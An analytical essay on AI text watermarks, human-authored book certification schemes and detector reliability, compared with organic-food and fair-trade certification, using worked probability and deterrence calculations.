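When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, many of the complaints came from people who used Claude to help with their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases could carry an AI signature even if press officers had only used Claude to clean up, translate or format them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, noted that the watermark could flag text that Claude had only proofread, which the Act exempts. According to Edwards, fiction writers were among the loudest critics because they feared a misleading mark could wreck their reputations.

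Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. In a proofread text nearly all the words are the writer's, so there may be too few of Claude's to detect the watermark. Anthropic also said that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

The simplified scheme suggests that Anthropic's reassurance holds better for short pieces than for long ones. Suppose that 80% of the words Claude chooses are favoured, and half of the writer's own. For the score to reach 4, Claude would have to choose about 210 words (21%) of a 1,000-word article, but only about 1,900 (2.4%) of an 80,000-word novel. The signal grows in proportion to the number of words Claude chooses, while the random noise grows only with the square root of the text's length, so light help throughout a long book can add up to a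 clear result. Correcting grammar and spelling leaves Claude little choice of words, so a proofread would stay below these figures. A novelist who had Claude smooth out her clumsier sentences could easily exceed them.

A writer who used some AI might still qualify for a human-made mark, depending on how much the scheme allows. A positive test on a long manuscript could therefore reflect either permitted use or cheating.

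Edwards mostly takes Anthropic's side. She argues that the wrong conclusions people draw from a watermark are a problem of social norms, and that Anthropic has been open about what the mark means. The Act neither requires nor forbids a mark on proofread text. She says the marks would lose most of their use if companies were allowed to mark only text made entirely by AI, because the law is meant to alert people to text that AI may have generated or altered. She advises writers whose reputations would not survive a Claude watermark not to use Claude, even for part of the work.

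That is sound advice for someone who sells work as human-made, but it is harsh on everyone else. If an author writes a book in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation is watermarked throughout, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude wrote the book in English and a person translated it into Portuguese, the watermark would be gone. A watermark test would therefore flag the book a person wrote and miss the one Claude wrote.

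Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that the rule will fall most heavily on people who use AI properly. This is largely right, because determined cheats can remove the mark and people with nothing to hide will leave it in place. A developer soon released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark, and Edwards expects the usual arms race to follow. She doubts that such tools put Anthropic in breach of the Act, which requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

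Edwards is more worried about how courts and platforms will use the marks. Lawyers could treat a watermark as proof of deception, or its absence as proof of honesty, whichever helps their client. Automated moderation could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

### What a missing mark is worth

OpenAI's detection figures show how differently the two results should count. Suppose that a publisher tests 200-token passages, half of them by people and half by ChatGPT, and that all the ChatGPT passages started with a watermark. Before the test, each passage has a 50% chance of being ChatGPT's. Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

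| Condition of the ChatGPT passages | Chance that ChatGPT wrote it, if the test finds a mark | Chance that ChatGPT wrote it, if the test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99% | 17% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |

A positive result is still strong evidence of AI use after editing. A negative result lowers the publisher's estimate of the chance that the text is AI-generated only from 50% to 46%, which hardly justifies running the test. The test would be more accurate on longer passages, but a writer hiding AI use can also edit more heavily. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* notes that someone could contribute little more than a few synonyms to a text and still pass.

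The example also makes the test look more reliable than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the writer could have used only ChatGPT. Some other systems add no watermark, or add one that the publisher has no way to detect.

Human-made images are a little easier to certify, because a photographer can offer a camera's signed record as evidence of how the picture was made. Writers have no equivalent. The people running a human-made scheme can question an author if a watermark test is positive, but even if every available detector found nothing, they would still have to find out how she wrote the book before certifying her.

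## Defining and checking a human-made claim

A certifier needs a rule about which methods count as human writing before it can ask how a novelist wrote her book. Nearly every scheme allows her to use a spelling checker but not to have a chatbot write the chapters. The rules differ for uses between those two, and some schemes have no settled rule for them.

### Where each scheme draws the line

The Authors Guild has the most detailed rules. It took its de minimis threshold for AI text from the US Copyright Office, which requires authors to exclude AI text above that threshold from a copyright application. Schwartz (2026) reports in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel* that Proudly Human, a certifier in Melbourne, uses the same standard.

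Copyright is an odd basis for a promise to readers because it protects the words of a book and not the bare ideas behind them. The Copyright Office has little reason to ask who thought of the plot, but a reader might care a good deal. The Authors Guild ran into this problem in March 2026, when it opened its mark to non-members and said that using AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining" did not disqualify a book. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called the exceptions "a little disappointing", and authors complained to the Guild directly. In response, the Guild accepted in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that a detailed AI outline could replace the author's own creativity, and it cut "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition.

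The cut removed a permission but did not add a ban, because the definition still covers only the text. The Guild's FAQ now says that brainstorming is acceptable "only at a very high level", and that using AI to develop characters and plot "falls outside of the spirit of Human Authored", even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. An author who got her plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself has therefore arguably met the definition while ignoring the guidance, and it would be hard to sue her for that.

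The Society of Authors, the British writers' association, uses the same logo with its own terms, so the logo can mean something slightly different on a British book than on an American one. According to the law firm Wiggin, authors sign a declaration that they did not produce the work with a generative model, with an exception for "assistive purposes" that include spelling, research and brainstorming. The British scheme has been open only to the Society's members and only for text, though the Society hopes to extend it to non-members and illustrated books.

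The British logo can't be used on books published before 2020, while the Guild has no such cut-off. The author Graham Edwards writes in *Proud to be a Human Author* (2026) that he can therefore use the logo only on his recent books. The British rule is presumably there because nobody doubts that a person wrote a novel published in 2005, but it means readers will see the logo on some of his books and not on others.

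Proudly Human permits spelling and grammar checks, transcription, research and early brainstorming, but no AI-written or AI-rewritten sentences. Books by People, a British certifier that works with publishers, is stricter about ideas. Its definition, quoted in Rare Book Monthly, requires that "structure, voice and character development originate from the author" and limits AI use to spelling or formatting. The free badge human made.it accepts grammar tools, accessibility tools and non-generative editing, but says that generative AI generally "has no place in the creative process".

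| Use of AI | Authors Guild | Society of Authors | Proudly Human | Books by People | human made.it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming | At a very high level | Yes | Yes, early on | No, read literally | No |
| Plot suggested by AI | Against the guidance | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| AI rewrites sentences | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
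| AI cover | Not under the mark | Outside the scheme | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The "unclear" entries matter most to anyone setting up a scheme. If a rule permits brainstorming and does not mention plots, an author who asked a chatbot for twenty plots and used one of them can honestly sign, though her readers may still feel cheated.

The Guild says authors cannot use AI for cover art, but its reason is that the mark should not appear on an AI-generated picture. That seems to allow a book with an AI-generated cover to carry the mark on its copyright page. The Guild certifies only the body of the work and allows AI-generated titles, tables of contents and indexes. It treats translations and audiobook narrations as separate works that need their own certificates.

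### How much is trifling?

Spell-check is harder to classify when the software suggests whole sentences. One novelist, commenting on an article about the Guild's scheme, asked whether she was at fault if she rejected the software's version of a sentence but then wrote something halfway between it and her own. Under the Guild's test of appreciable change, one such sentence is a small change, but a thousand are a large one. If she did this to 2% of the roughly 5,000 sentences in an 80,000-word novel, AI would have influenced about 100 sentences, or 1,600 words, and the Guild has no rule for deciding whether that is trifling.

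Some schemes have tried to set a minimum human share. Not By AI lets people use its badges if a person made at least 90% of the work. Authortegrity, a service from a book-cover designer, planned to count a book as human-authored if people wrote half of it, but its app is on hold. In an 80,000-word novel, those limits would allow 8,000 and 40,000 words of AI text. Not By AI doesn't measure the share. Its founder told Website Planet that there was no reliable way to separate AI-assisted from fully human work, so it asks free users for a pledge instead. He also said that many paying users avoid AI altogether, although the rule doesn't require it.

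The Certificate of Embodied Production, a musicians' scheme, covers recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction (software that shifts notes onto the beat). Its founders argue in Hypebot's *Human First Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* that a human-made claim must be specific enough for someone to test. Banning named techniques makes a claim easier to test than banning "AI", because an auditor with the session files can look for each one. These rules also narrow the market, since they exclude many singers who use pitch correction but have never used a music generator.

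### A promise with a name attached

The Guild's self-certification starts with an identity check. The Guild checks members when they join, and Veriff, an outside verification company, checks non-members. If a book has several authors, each must sign the licence that contains the promise. Each title gets its own registration number. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub.

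The identity check lets the Guild pursue a real person if the promise proves false, and makes it harder for a cheat to come back under another pen name.

The limit of ten titles a year probably does more than the fee to keep out mass producers. The Verge's *Really, you made this without AI?* (2026) mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who told The New York Times that she had produced more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year and earned six figures. She could easily have paid the fees, which at $10 a title would have come to a little over $2,000. The limit would have kept the mark off at least 95% of the books, unless the Guild made an exception for her.

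Publishers can now license the mark in batches, with volume discounts. This is convenient, but the promise that a book is human-made then comes from the publisher, and only the author knows how it was written.

Other schemes require less. The Authenticity Initiative charges $50 a year for a seal and checks that an author has a genuine social media presence and books on sale, according to *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. These checks show only that the author exists. Displaying the human made.it badge isn't necessarily a claim about any work, because its owners also invite people who merely "value the arts" to display it. A shopper who sees the badge on a website can't tell whether it means that the work is human-made or that the site's owner supports the arts.

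| Scheme | Price | What the certifier examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Free to members, $10 a title for others | Identity and a signed licence |
| Human Authored (UK) | Free to members | A signed declaration |
| Proudly Human | $99 in February 2026, $10 for a first book in April | Identity, declarations and the text |
| Books by People | Depends on the publisher's turnover and number of titles | Accounts of the writing, manuscript history and the text |
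| Verify My Writing | Up to $90 to scan, $10 for certificates | The text, with a detector |
| human made.it | Free | Nothing before use |

The lower Proudly Human price comes from BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026) and may be an introductory offer. Another newcomer, AI-Free, a startup that certifies photographs and other creative work, is giving away its first 10,000 certificates, according to Digital Camera World's *Photographers can now get an "AI-free" badge showing that work is human-made*. Despite its name, AI-Free permits some uses of AI.

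### Asking to see the drafts

The Verge found that most of the services it looked at ask creators to show sketches or written drafts to a human auditor. It judged this method extremely laborious but the most reliable available. That seems right, because a writer usually leaves behind abandoned openings, notes and drafts that show how the text changed.

Books by People comes closest to this among the book schemes. It initially certified whole publishers. The Hustle's *In the AI age, human-made is the new organic* describes a questionnaire on workflows and AI use, followed by checks on the editorial process, signed declarations and a review of a sample of recent titles. In October 2025 it had four founding publishers, all small British independents, and its first certified book was Gonzalo C. Garcia's *Telenovela*, from Galley Beggar Press (Publishers Weekly, *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025*, 2025).

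Sampling is cheap, but it misses a lot when the cheating is rare. Suppose a publisher has 40 recent titles, AI wrote four of them, and the certifier picks five at random. The chance that all five are honest is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

so the sample contains a bad book only 43% of the time, and the certifier still has to recognise it. Books By People now describes a short review of each title, based on "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis", which closes that hole.

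In some cases, Proudly Human (2026) has certified everything a producer makes, including all the content of Manager Tools, a training company with three podcasts, the digital publisher Quibble, and a newspaper columnist. New episodes and columns keep appearing, so a certificate for the producer depends mostly on the producer's word, though BriefGlance mentions later audits, particularly of e-books, which are easy to change after certification.

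Drafts are imperfect evidence too. A chatbot can turn a finished chapter into a rough draft as easily as it can do the reverse, so a patient cheat could fake a set of drafts. Honest authors may have thrown theirs away. Someone also has to pay for the checking. If an auditor spends two hours on a title at $40 an hour, the check costs $80, eight times the Guild's fee.

A record made while an author works is harder to fake afterwards. WritersLogic, software for writers, records the pattern of the writing process and keeps only a hash of the words, so an author can show how a book developed without handing over the manuscript. Its developer describes this in a comment on the same article that drew the novelist's question about halfway sentences. But the recording only shows typing, and someone can type out a chatbot's novel. At 40 words a minute, typing 80,000 words takes about 33 hours, plus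 time for plausible pauses and corrections. That would deter someone who publishes 200 books a year, but not someone with a lot at stake in one book. A program could also imitate the keystrokes. Recording also doesn't help with books that already exist.

Proof I Did It stores its certificates on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This protects the certificate but not the judgement behind it, so if the verifier was wrong about the author, the mistake stays on the record. The Verge's view that this method is much more reliable than detection software is therefore slightly off.

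### What a detector gets wrong

Checking the text itself requires no effort from the author. Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through Pangram, a commercial detector that analyzes style, and offers a "Certified Human Written" seal for a score of 95 or more out of 100. Proudly Human uses several detectors and won't say how its system works, to stop people from gaming it.

Suppose 1,000 authors apply for a mark and AI wrote 20 of the manuscripts. A detector that catches 90% of AI manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will find 18 of the 20. It will also flag about 10 of the 980 human-written manuscripts, so roughly a third of its 28 or so flags will be wrong.

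The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| AI-written, out of 1,000 | Caught | Human authors accused | Share of flags that are wrong | AI-written share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 250 | 225 | 7 or 8 | 3% | 3.3% |

In the first row, the detector helps readers by cutting the share of AI books from 2% to 0.2%, but it also wrongly flags ten novelists. A voluntary mark that openly tests manuscripts should mostly attract honest people, so it will probably be near the top of the table, where a flag is the weakest evidence that a book is AI-written.

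Proudly Human's founders are confident that their method is right 99% of the time. If that holds for both kinds of manuscript, a third of the flags in the first row would still be wrong. If it is an average over all manuscripts, we learn very little from it, because a system that passed all of these 1,000 would be right 98% of the time.

Schwartz heard about a philosopher who submitted two essays to Proudly Human, one of his own and one by Claude, which he had painstakingly trained to imitate him. Proudly Human caught the imitation, but a random guess would have been right half the time.

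Secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the 99% figure, but openness helps cheats, who can buy a score from a detector, revise the text and buy another until it passes.

Detector results make more sense as a reason to investigate further. If a certifier asked only the 28 flagged authors for drafts, at $80 each, it would spend about $2,240 instead of the $80,000 needed to audit all 1,000. But the scans would cost $90,000 at Verify My Writing's top price, so the certifier would save money only with a bulk discount. Newsrooms already use detectors in roughly this way. The trade magazine Press Gazette has launched a tool that uses Pangram and other software to sort copy into "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" and "Human Made" before publication, according to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content*. An editor can resolve a false alarm by calling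 the reporter.

### Who can punish a false mark

In the United States, the owner of a certification mark can't use it on its own goods and can't refuse it to anyone who meets the standard. The owner also has to control how others use the mark, or a competitor can ask the trademark office to cancel it. The Authors Guild therefore says that it has to enforce its mark to keep it, and it expects to pay at least one person to look for misuse. Its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* also forbid users to rotate the logo, crop it or add a drop shadow.

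A certifier's duty to control its mark doesn't require perfection. In 1990 a US appeals court let Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and building materials for safety, keep its marks even though some manufacturers had misused them. But Underwriters Laboratories inspects factories, and a certifier that has never examined a manuscript would have less evidence of control if someone challenged its mark.

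British law requires more paperwork. The mark's owner has to file regulations that set out what the mark certifies and how the owner will test for it, supervise users and settle disputes. Books by People says that the UK Intellectual Property Office examined and approved its regulations. This approval means that the rules are legally sound, but it doesn't show that officials have checked any books.

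An author who licenses the Guild's mark and lies about how the book was written breaches the licence contract and infringes the trademark. Writer Beware found a clause in the 2025 licence that lets the Guild make such an author notify every distributor and customer who may have received the book, which might harm a popular novelist more than paying damages.

Consumer law also covers anyone who puts "no AI" on a cover without joining a certification scheme. US federal law bans deceptive commercial practices, and state laws often let buyers sue. EU law always treats displaying a quality mark without the necessary authorisation as an unfair practice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court first. Enforcement is difficult in practice because each reader loses only the price of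 a novel and someone has to prove that the claim was false, which is also a problem for certifiers.

A self-written "no AI" claim also has no definition, so a court would have to ask what ordinary buyers take it to mean. A court could judge certifiers' labels the same way. Writer Beware calls honour-system certificates "deceptive by their very nature", because readers will assume that somebody checked. That is too strong for a scheme whose website says plainly that it relies on self-certification, though few people who see a logo read the scheme's website.

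### The deterrence sum

Suppose a false mark brings in an extra $2,000 over the life of a book, costs $10, and the certifier catches 2% of cheats. Lying pays on average unless

0.02 × penalty > $2,000 − $10

so the penalty has to exceed $99,500.

The fee hardly affects this. Raising it from $10 to $100 brings the figure down only to $95,000, and honest authors would pay the increase too. Catching more people works much better:

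| Share of cheats caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | $99,500 |
| 10% | $19,900 |
| 50% | $3,980 |

Random audits are one way to catch more cheats. Suppose the certifier asks one author in ten for drafts and recognises half of the cheats it audits. It would then catch about 7% of cheats, up from 2%, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall to about $29,000. At $80 an audit, this costs $8 per registered title, which a $10 fee could cover if every author paid it and the certifier had no other expenses.

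Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, says that a dishonest author risks liability of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". If that were the typical outcome, an author would expect to lose money by cheating even if the Guild caught only 2% of cheats. But she also says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no money set aside for lawsuits. A $10 fee on each of the 5,000 titles certified by March 2026 would have raised $50,000, which is less than the cost of one case, and the Guild collected less than that because members pay nothing. If the Guild caught 2% of cheats, sued one in five of those and let the others go with a warning, the penalty would have to be nearly $500,000 for an author to expect to lose money by cheating.

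More often, the certifier will probably send a stern letter and ask Amazon to take the book down. Losing only the $2,000 would not deter a cheat unless the certifier caught at least 99.5% of cheats.

Established authors have more to lose than the calculation allows for, since exposure could drive away their publisher and most of their readers. The penalty is lightest for an anonymous seller with a dozen pen names, the person the scheme is most meant to keep out. For that seller, the identity check and the annual limit matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

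### Friedman's objections

Jane Friedman reports on the publishing business, belongs to the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it. In March 2026 she nonetheless wrote that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* includes her criticisms and Rasenberger's full reply.

Rasenberger answered that no detector is accurate enough yet, that the Guild will use one if that changes, and that much of the economy relies on promises backed by law. The Guild's FAQ compares the label to a book contract, in which every author guarantees that the book is her own original work. Publishers don't verify this before signing, and nobody calls these contracts an honour system.

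A human-made claim is similar to the guarantee an author gives in a book contract, but that guarantee works partly because other people can notice when it is false. An editor works with the author for months, and the publisher can withhold money. Readers can do neither. Plagiarism also tends to come out because the victim recognises her own sentences, but a writer is unlikely to find her own paragraphs word for word in an AI-written novel.

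Friedman worries mainly about ordinary authors, not scammers. She thinks many aren't candid about their AI use, or believe that their own use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run Pangram on their contracted authors' work, she estimated that 25% to 50% of nonfiction manuscripts contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She calls the estimate a hunch, and "assisted" covers a lot of harmless editing. Still, it counts against the Guild's comparison, because these authors had all signed contracts. Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest and afraid of liability, and that the mark is voluntary, so those who use AI don't have to apply. That answers the worry about liars, but it doesn't help authors who sincerely think that letting a chatbot smooth their prose counts as a grammar check. The Guild could easily reduce that problem by putting a few worked examples next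 to the signature box.

Friedman also doubts that the mark is worth anything. She knew of no study showing that certified books sell better, and publishers did not seem eager. She suspects that the scheme appeals to angry or insecure writers and that advertising one's humanity may look like weakness. Rasenberger replied that members had asked for it and that the Guild doesn't expect to break even. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads many Kindle novels, told her she would value such a signal if it involved more than passing a captcha.

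If Friedman is right about the market, false claims are much easier to deter, because there is little reason to fake a mark that earns nothing. A false mark would be worth $2,000 only if readers came to trust the real one. The Guild can therefore run light checks now, but it will need stricter ones if the scheme succeeds.

Friedman raised another objection that Rasenberger's reply doesn't address. Writers already accuse one another of using AI, and a scheme that relies on readers and authors to report suspicious books lets them take those accusations to the Guild. The Guild then has to decide whether to believe the accuser or the author without a reliable detector.

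### How disputed claims have come out

Promises not to have used AI have already proved false. Writer Beware cites the cover of the fantasy novel *Bob the Wizard*, whose artist swore that he had not used AI but turned out to have done so. No certifier had backed his assurance, and it fooled people who had asked about AI.

The case of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, is less clear. Reviewers ran the text through a detector and concluded that AI had written it. After The New York Times reported their suspicions, Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped distributing the book in Britain, according to Indie Author Magazine's *US, UK Author Societies Join Forces to Help Identify Human Authored Works*. Ballard denies using AI but says a friend who helped edit the book before she self-published it may have done so.

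If Ballard's account is right, she could have signed the Guild's licence in good faith, and it's unclear what the consequences would have been. Rasenberger told Friedman that authors are liable if they register a book they know contains AI text. The FAQ says that using the mark on a book with AI-generated text is a breach, but doesn't mention whether the author has to know about the text. Proudly Human's Trevor Woods told The Verge that his company takes legal action against people who refuse to stop using its label, which would give an author in Ballard's position a chance to withdraw it first.

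An author can vouch for her own writing, but editors, copyeditors and sometimes friends also work on a book, and any of them might paste a difficult paragraph into a chatbot. A certifier that wants a promise about the whole text should tell authors to get the same promise from everyone who edits it, and to keep both the version they sent out and the one that came back.

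## What organic and fair-trade certification show

Organic certifiers in the United States face a larger version of the novelist's problem with her copyeditor, because a farmer can follow every rule and a broker can still mix her corn with nonorganic corn. They have far more help than certifiers of human-made books. US law defines "organic", inspectors visit farms, laboratories test samples and federal prosecutors pursue fraud, yet one man sold fake organic grain for about seven years.

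### How a farm gets certified

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) leaves most of the checking to certifiers, which are state agriculture departments and private organisations it has accredited. A farm applies to one of them with an organic system plan. The plan describes the farm's practices and the substances it uses (Produce Blue Book, *Residue Testing for Organics*, 2014). The certifier reviews the plan and sends an inspector to see whether the fields, stores and receipts match it. An inspector returns every year, and the farmer must keep the plan up to date under the procedure in USDA's *Organic System Plans, Organic System Plan Updates, and Notification of Changes* (2024).

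A farm picks its certifier and pays the fees, typically several hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. The certificate covers all or part of the operation. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines certification as the certifier's decision that an operation complies with the law, so certifiers don't certify individual sacks of grain. Books by People similarly started by certifying publishers instead of books.

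Organic certification relies on laboratory tests as well as paperwork. Since January 2013, certifiers have had to take samples from at least 5% of the operations they certify each year, according to the Organic Trade Association's *National Organic Program*. If a test finds a forbidden residue, the U.S. Code requires an investigation and lets the authorities make the farmer prove that she didn't apply the substance. No scheme for labelling human-made content has an equivalent rule for an author whose manuscript tests positive for an AI watermark, although a licence could easily include one.

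If certifiers sample only 5% of farms a year, many cheats can go untested for years. If they chose farms at random, each farm would have a 23% chance of being sampled at least once in five years (1 − 0.95⁵). Samples from a farm's own crop also wouldn't reveal cheating that happens after the grain leaves the farm.

### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri and owned a grain brokerage in Iowa. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that the grain he sold came from those fields. Some of it came from other growers, some came from his fields after they had been sprayed with forbidden chemicals, and some was organic grain mixed with ordinary grain.

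Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). Over 90% of it was falsely labelled as organic. In 2016 his corn sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States, and his soybean sales about 8% of the organic soybeans. If 90% of his corn was falsely labelled that year, the fake corn equalled about 6% of the comparable organic crop.

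Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, whose meat shops then sold as organic. Shoppers had no way to notice, because the meat, dairy and eggs were "virtually indistinguishable" from conventional ones, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*. Honest organic farmers lost money too, because the falsely labeled grain added to the supply they competed with.

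Prosecutors credited criminal investigators from the FBI and USDA's inspector general with bringing the fraud to light. Whatever prompted their investigation, the yearly inspections required for Constant's certified fields hadn't stopped him. A farm inspector sees only what happens on the farm, and much of this fraud took place in a brokerage's sales records.

A judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him, knowing that he was selling their grain as organic, got sentences of 3, 20 and 24 months. He had paid them more than $10 million in total, and the judge ordered each to forfeit $1 million. They will have spent most of the $10 million on growing the crops, so the forfeitures were harsher than they look next to that sum, but the prison terms probably did more to frighten other farmers.

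### Tighter rules since 2024

USDA rewrote its rules after the fraud to close gaps along the whole supply chain. The new rule, *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), took full effect on 19 March 2024. Each organic shipment into the country now needs an electronic import certificate from an accredited certifier, according to a notice from US customs' Cargo Systems Messaging Service. Most importers, traders and brokers must now hold organic certification, as must facilities that store organic products, though most shops remain exempt (National Law Review, *Implementation of Strengthening Organic Enforcement Rule Begins this Month*). Certifiers must also visit some operations unannounced and check that each one grew or bought enough organic produce to account for what it sold.

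Of these changes, the check on quantities would have hurt Constant most. If a farm has 1,000 organic acres that yield 150 bushels each, it can't honestly sell more than 150,000 bushels of its own corn, and an inspector can work that out without laboratory tests.

The early evidence on the new rules is thin. Jennifer Tucker, who runs USDA's organic programme, said in early 2025 that "up to 95 percent" of import certificates were valid, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025). That is better than having no certificates, but a valid certificate means that the paperwork is in order, and at least one in twenty still wasn't valid. Import certificates also wouldn't catch domestic fraud like Constant's, or that of Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer who planted treated seed, which the organic rules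 prohibit, and hid it from the state. Haines was sentenced to 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, in *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*.

### How fair trade pays growers

Shoppers pay more for organic food partly because it costs more to grow. Fair trade, by contrast, is meant to raise the incomes of poor farmers. Buyers of fair-trade coffee pay at least a minimum price, which *The Economics of Fair Trade* describes as a floor meant to cover the average cost of sustainable production. Buyers and growers can agree on a higher price for better coffee. Buyers also pay a premium on top of the price, and growers' cooperatives vote on how to spend it.

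During the coffee crisis of 2001–03, the market price averaged about 61¢ a pound. The fair-trade minimum price for Central American coffee was $1.21 and the premium was 5¢, so a pound sold as fair trade should have earned $1.26, more than twice the market price. When the market price is above the minimum, growers get the market price plus the premium.

To qualify for fair-trade certification, small family farmers have to organise in democratic cooperatives and meet standards such as those on child labour and pesticides. Since 2004 growers have paid for certification themselves. It allows them to sell on fair-trade terms but doesn't guarantee that they will find buyers on those terms.

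### How free entry used up the gain

The missing guarantee mattered a great deal. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, studied an association of about 100 Central American coffee cooperatives that had certified its entire crop. They had records of 11,602 deliveries to the association and 3,764 sales by it between 1997 and 2009. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as fair trade and the rest on the ordinary market. The difference between the two prices shows how much the label added to the price of the same coffee.

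Their argument starts from the fact that any cooperative that meets the standard can join. Cooperatives will keep joining as long as certification pays, and each newcomer takes some of the sales. Entry stops when, on average,

s × (premium + shortfall) = c

Here s is the share of certified coffee that sells on fair-trade terms and c is the cost of certification per pound. The shortfall is the amount by which the market price is below the floor, or zero if it isn't below. With a 10¢ premium, no shortfall and a cost of 3¢, s is 30%. A statistical estimate based on the association's sales gives a share of 31.6% when the market price is at or above the floor. That is close to the formula's figure but slightly higher than the association's actual share in any single year.

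A higher fair-trade price attracts more growers, so each one sells less coffee at that price. The association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as fair trade in any year, and the share fell to 13% at the worst of the crisis, when the label was worth most.

| Average price the association received, 1997–2009 | Cents a pound |
|---|---|
| Without fair trade | 110.7 |
| What it actually received | 115.0 |
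| If all its coffee had sold on fair-trade terms | 135.4 |

Before certification costs, growers got about 17% of what the scheme could have given them. After those costs, they gained 2.5¢ a pound over the whole period but lost 1.2¢ a pound from 2005 to 2009. The median Guatemalan grower gained $20 to $50 a year.

De Janvry and colleagues found little sign of cheating. Buyers paid what the rules required, and inspectors apparently certified the right people. But certifiers earned a fee for each certificate, so they had no reason to turn growers away when there was already too much certified coffee. By one estimate the paper cites, eligible growers could produce about seven times as much coffee as the fair-trade market could absorb.

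The scheme's benefits were above average between 2001 and 2003, when growers gained about 10¢ for every certified pound while the market paid them 61¢. A 17% rise in price is worth more to a family when prices have collapsed. The study covers only one association and leaves out other possible benefits, such as credit before the harvest. Some cooperatives seem to have valued the scheme as insurance and kept paying for it in good years. Others left after 2006, all citing the cost.

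In January 2011 the floor rose to $1.40 and the premium doubled to 20¢. The formula suggests this would have helped growers less than it sounds. If certification still cost 3¢ a pound, enough growers would join to bring the share down to 15%, and the average gain would again be zero in years when the market price was above the floor.

Human-made marks are just as open. Any human author qualifies, and so does nearly every book published before chatbots existed, at least under the Authors Guild's terms. Far more books could carry the mark than the readers who care about it will buy. The fees would waste little money, since $10 a title is trivial compared with 3¢ on every pound of coffee. The larger risk is that authors join expecting higher sales, but so many other novels carry the mark that it earns them nothing extra and only keeps their work from being mistaken for AI writing.

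A certifier could prevent this by limiting the number of marks it issues, but that would exclude honest authors and make their unmarked books look AI-made. De Janvry and colleagues considered stricter eligibility for coffee and weren't optimistic, because so many growers are deserving and rival labels can always certify them.

### What shoppers did in 26 stores

Growers gain only if shoppers act on the label. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested whether they do in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. The test used the chain's two best-selling fair-trade coffees, both sold from bins. Each store's bins carried a fair-trade label for four weeks and, for another four weeks, a label of the same size and colour that only named the brand. Stores were randomly assigned to start with one label or the other. This design separates the effect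 of the fair-trade message from the effect of putting any label on a bin.

Sales of the two coffees rose by about 10% when they carried the fair-trade label at the same price. Sales of an unlabelled French roast, the closest substitute for the more popular coffee, fell by about 9%, so some shoppers were switching from it to the labelled coffee.

In a second test, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a label presenting the increase as support for fair trade.

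| Coffee | Price change | Change in pounds sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast Regular | $11.99 to $12.99 | +2% | About +11% |
| Coffee Blend | $10.99 to $11.99 | −30% | About −24% |

Buyers of the cheaper coffee mostly switched to the only other coffee priced at $10.99. Buyers of the more expensive one apparently didn't mind paying more, though the estimate is imprecise, ranging from a fall in sales of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. Still, buyers' earlier reactions to price changes on the same coffee without such a label suggest that sales would have fallen by about a third.

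The store sales are much better evidence than a survey. In a 2006 poll that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50¢ a pound extra for fair trade, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. When the stores charged the extra dollar, sales of the cheaper coffee fell by a third.

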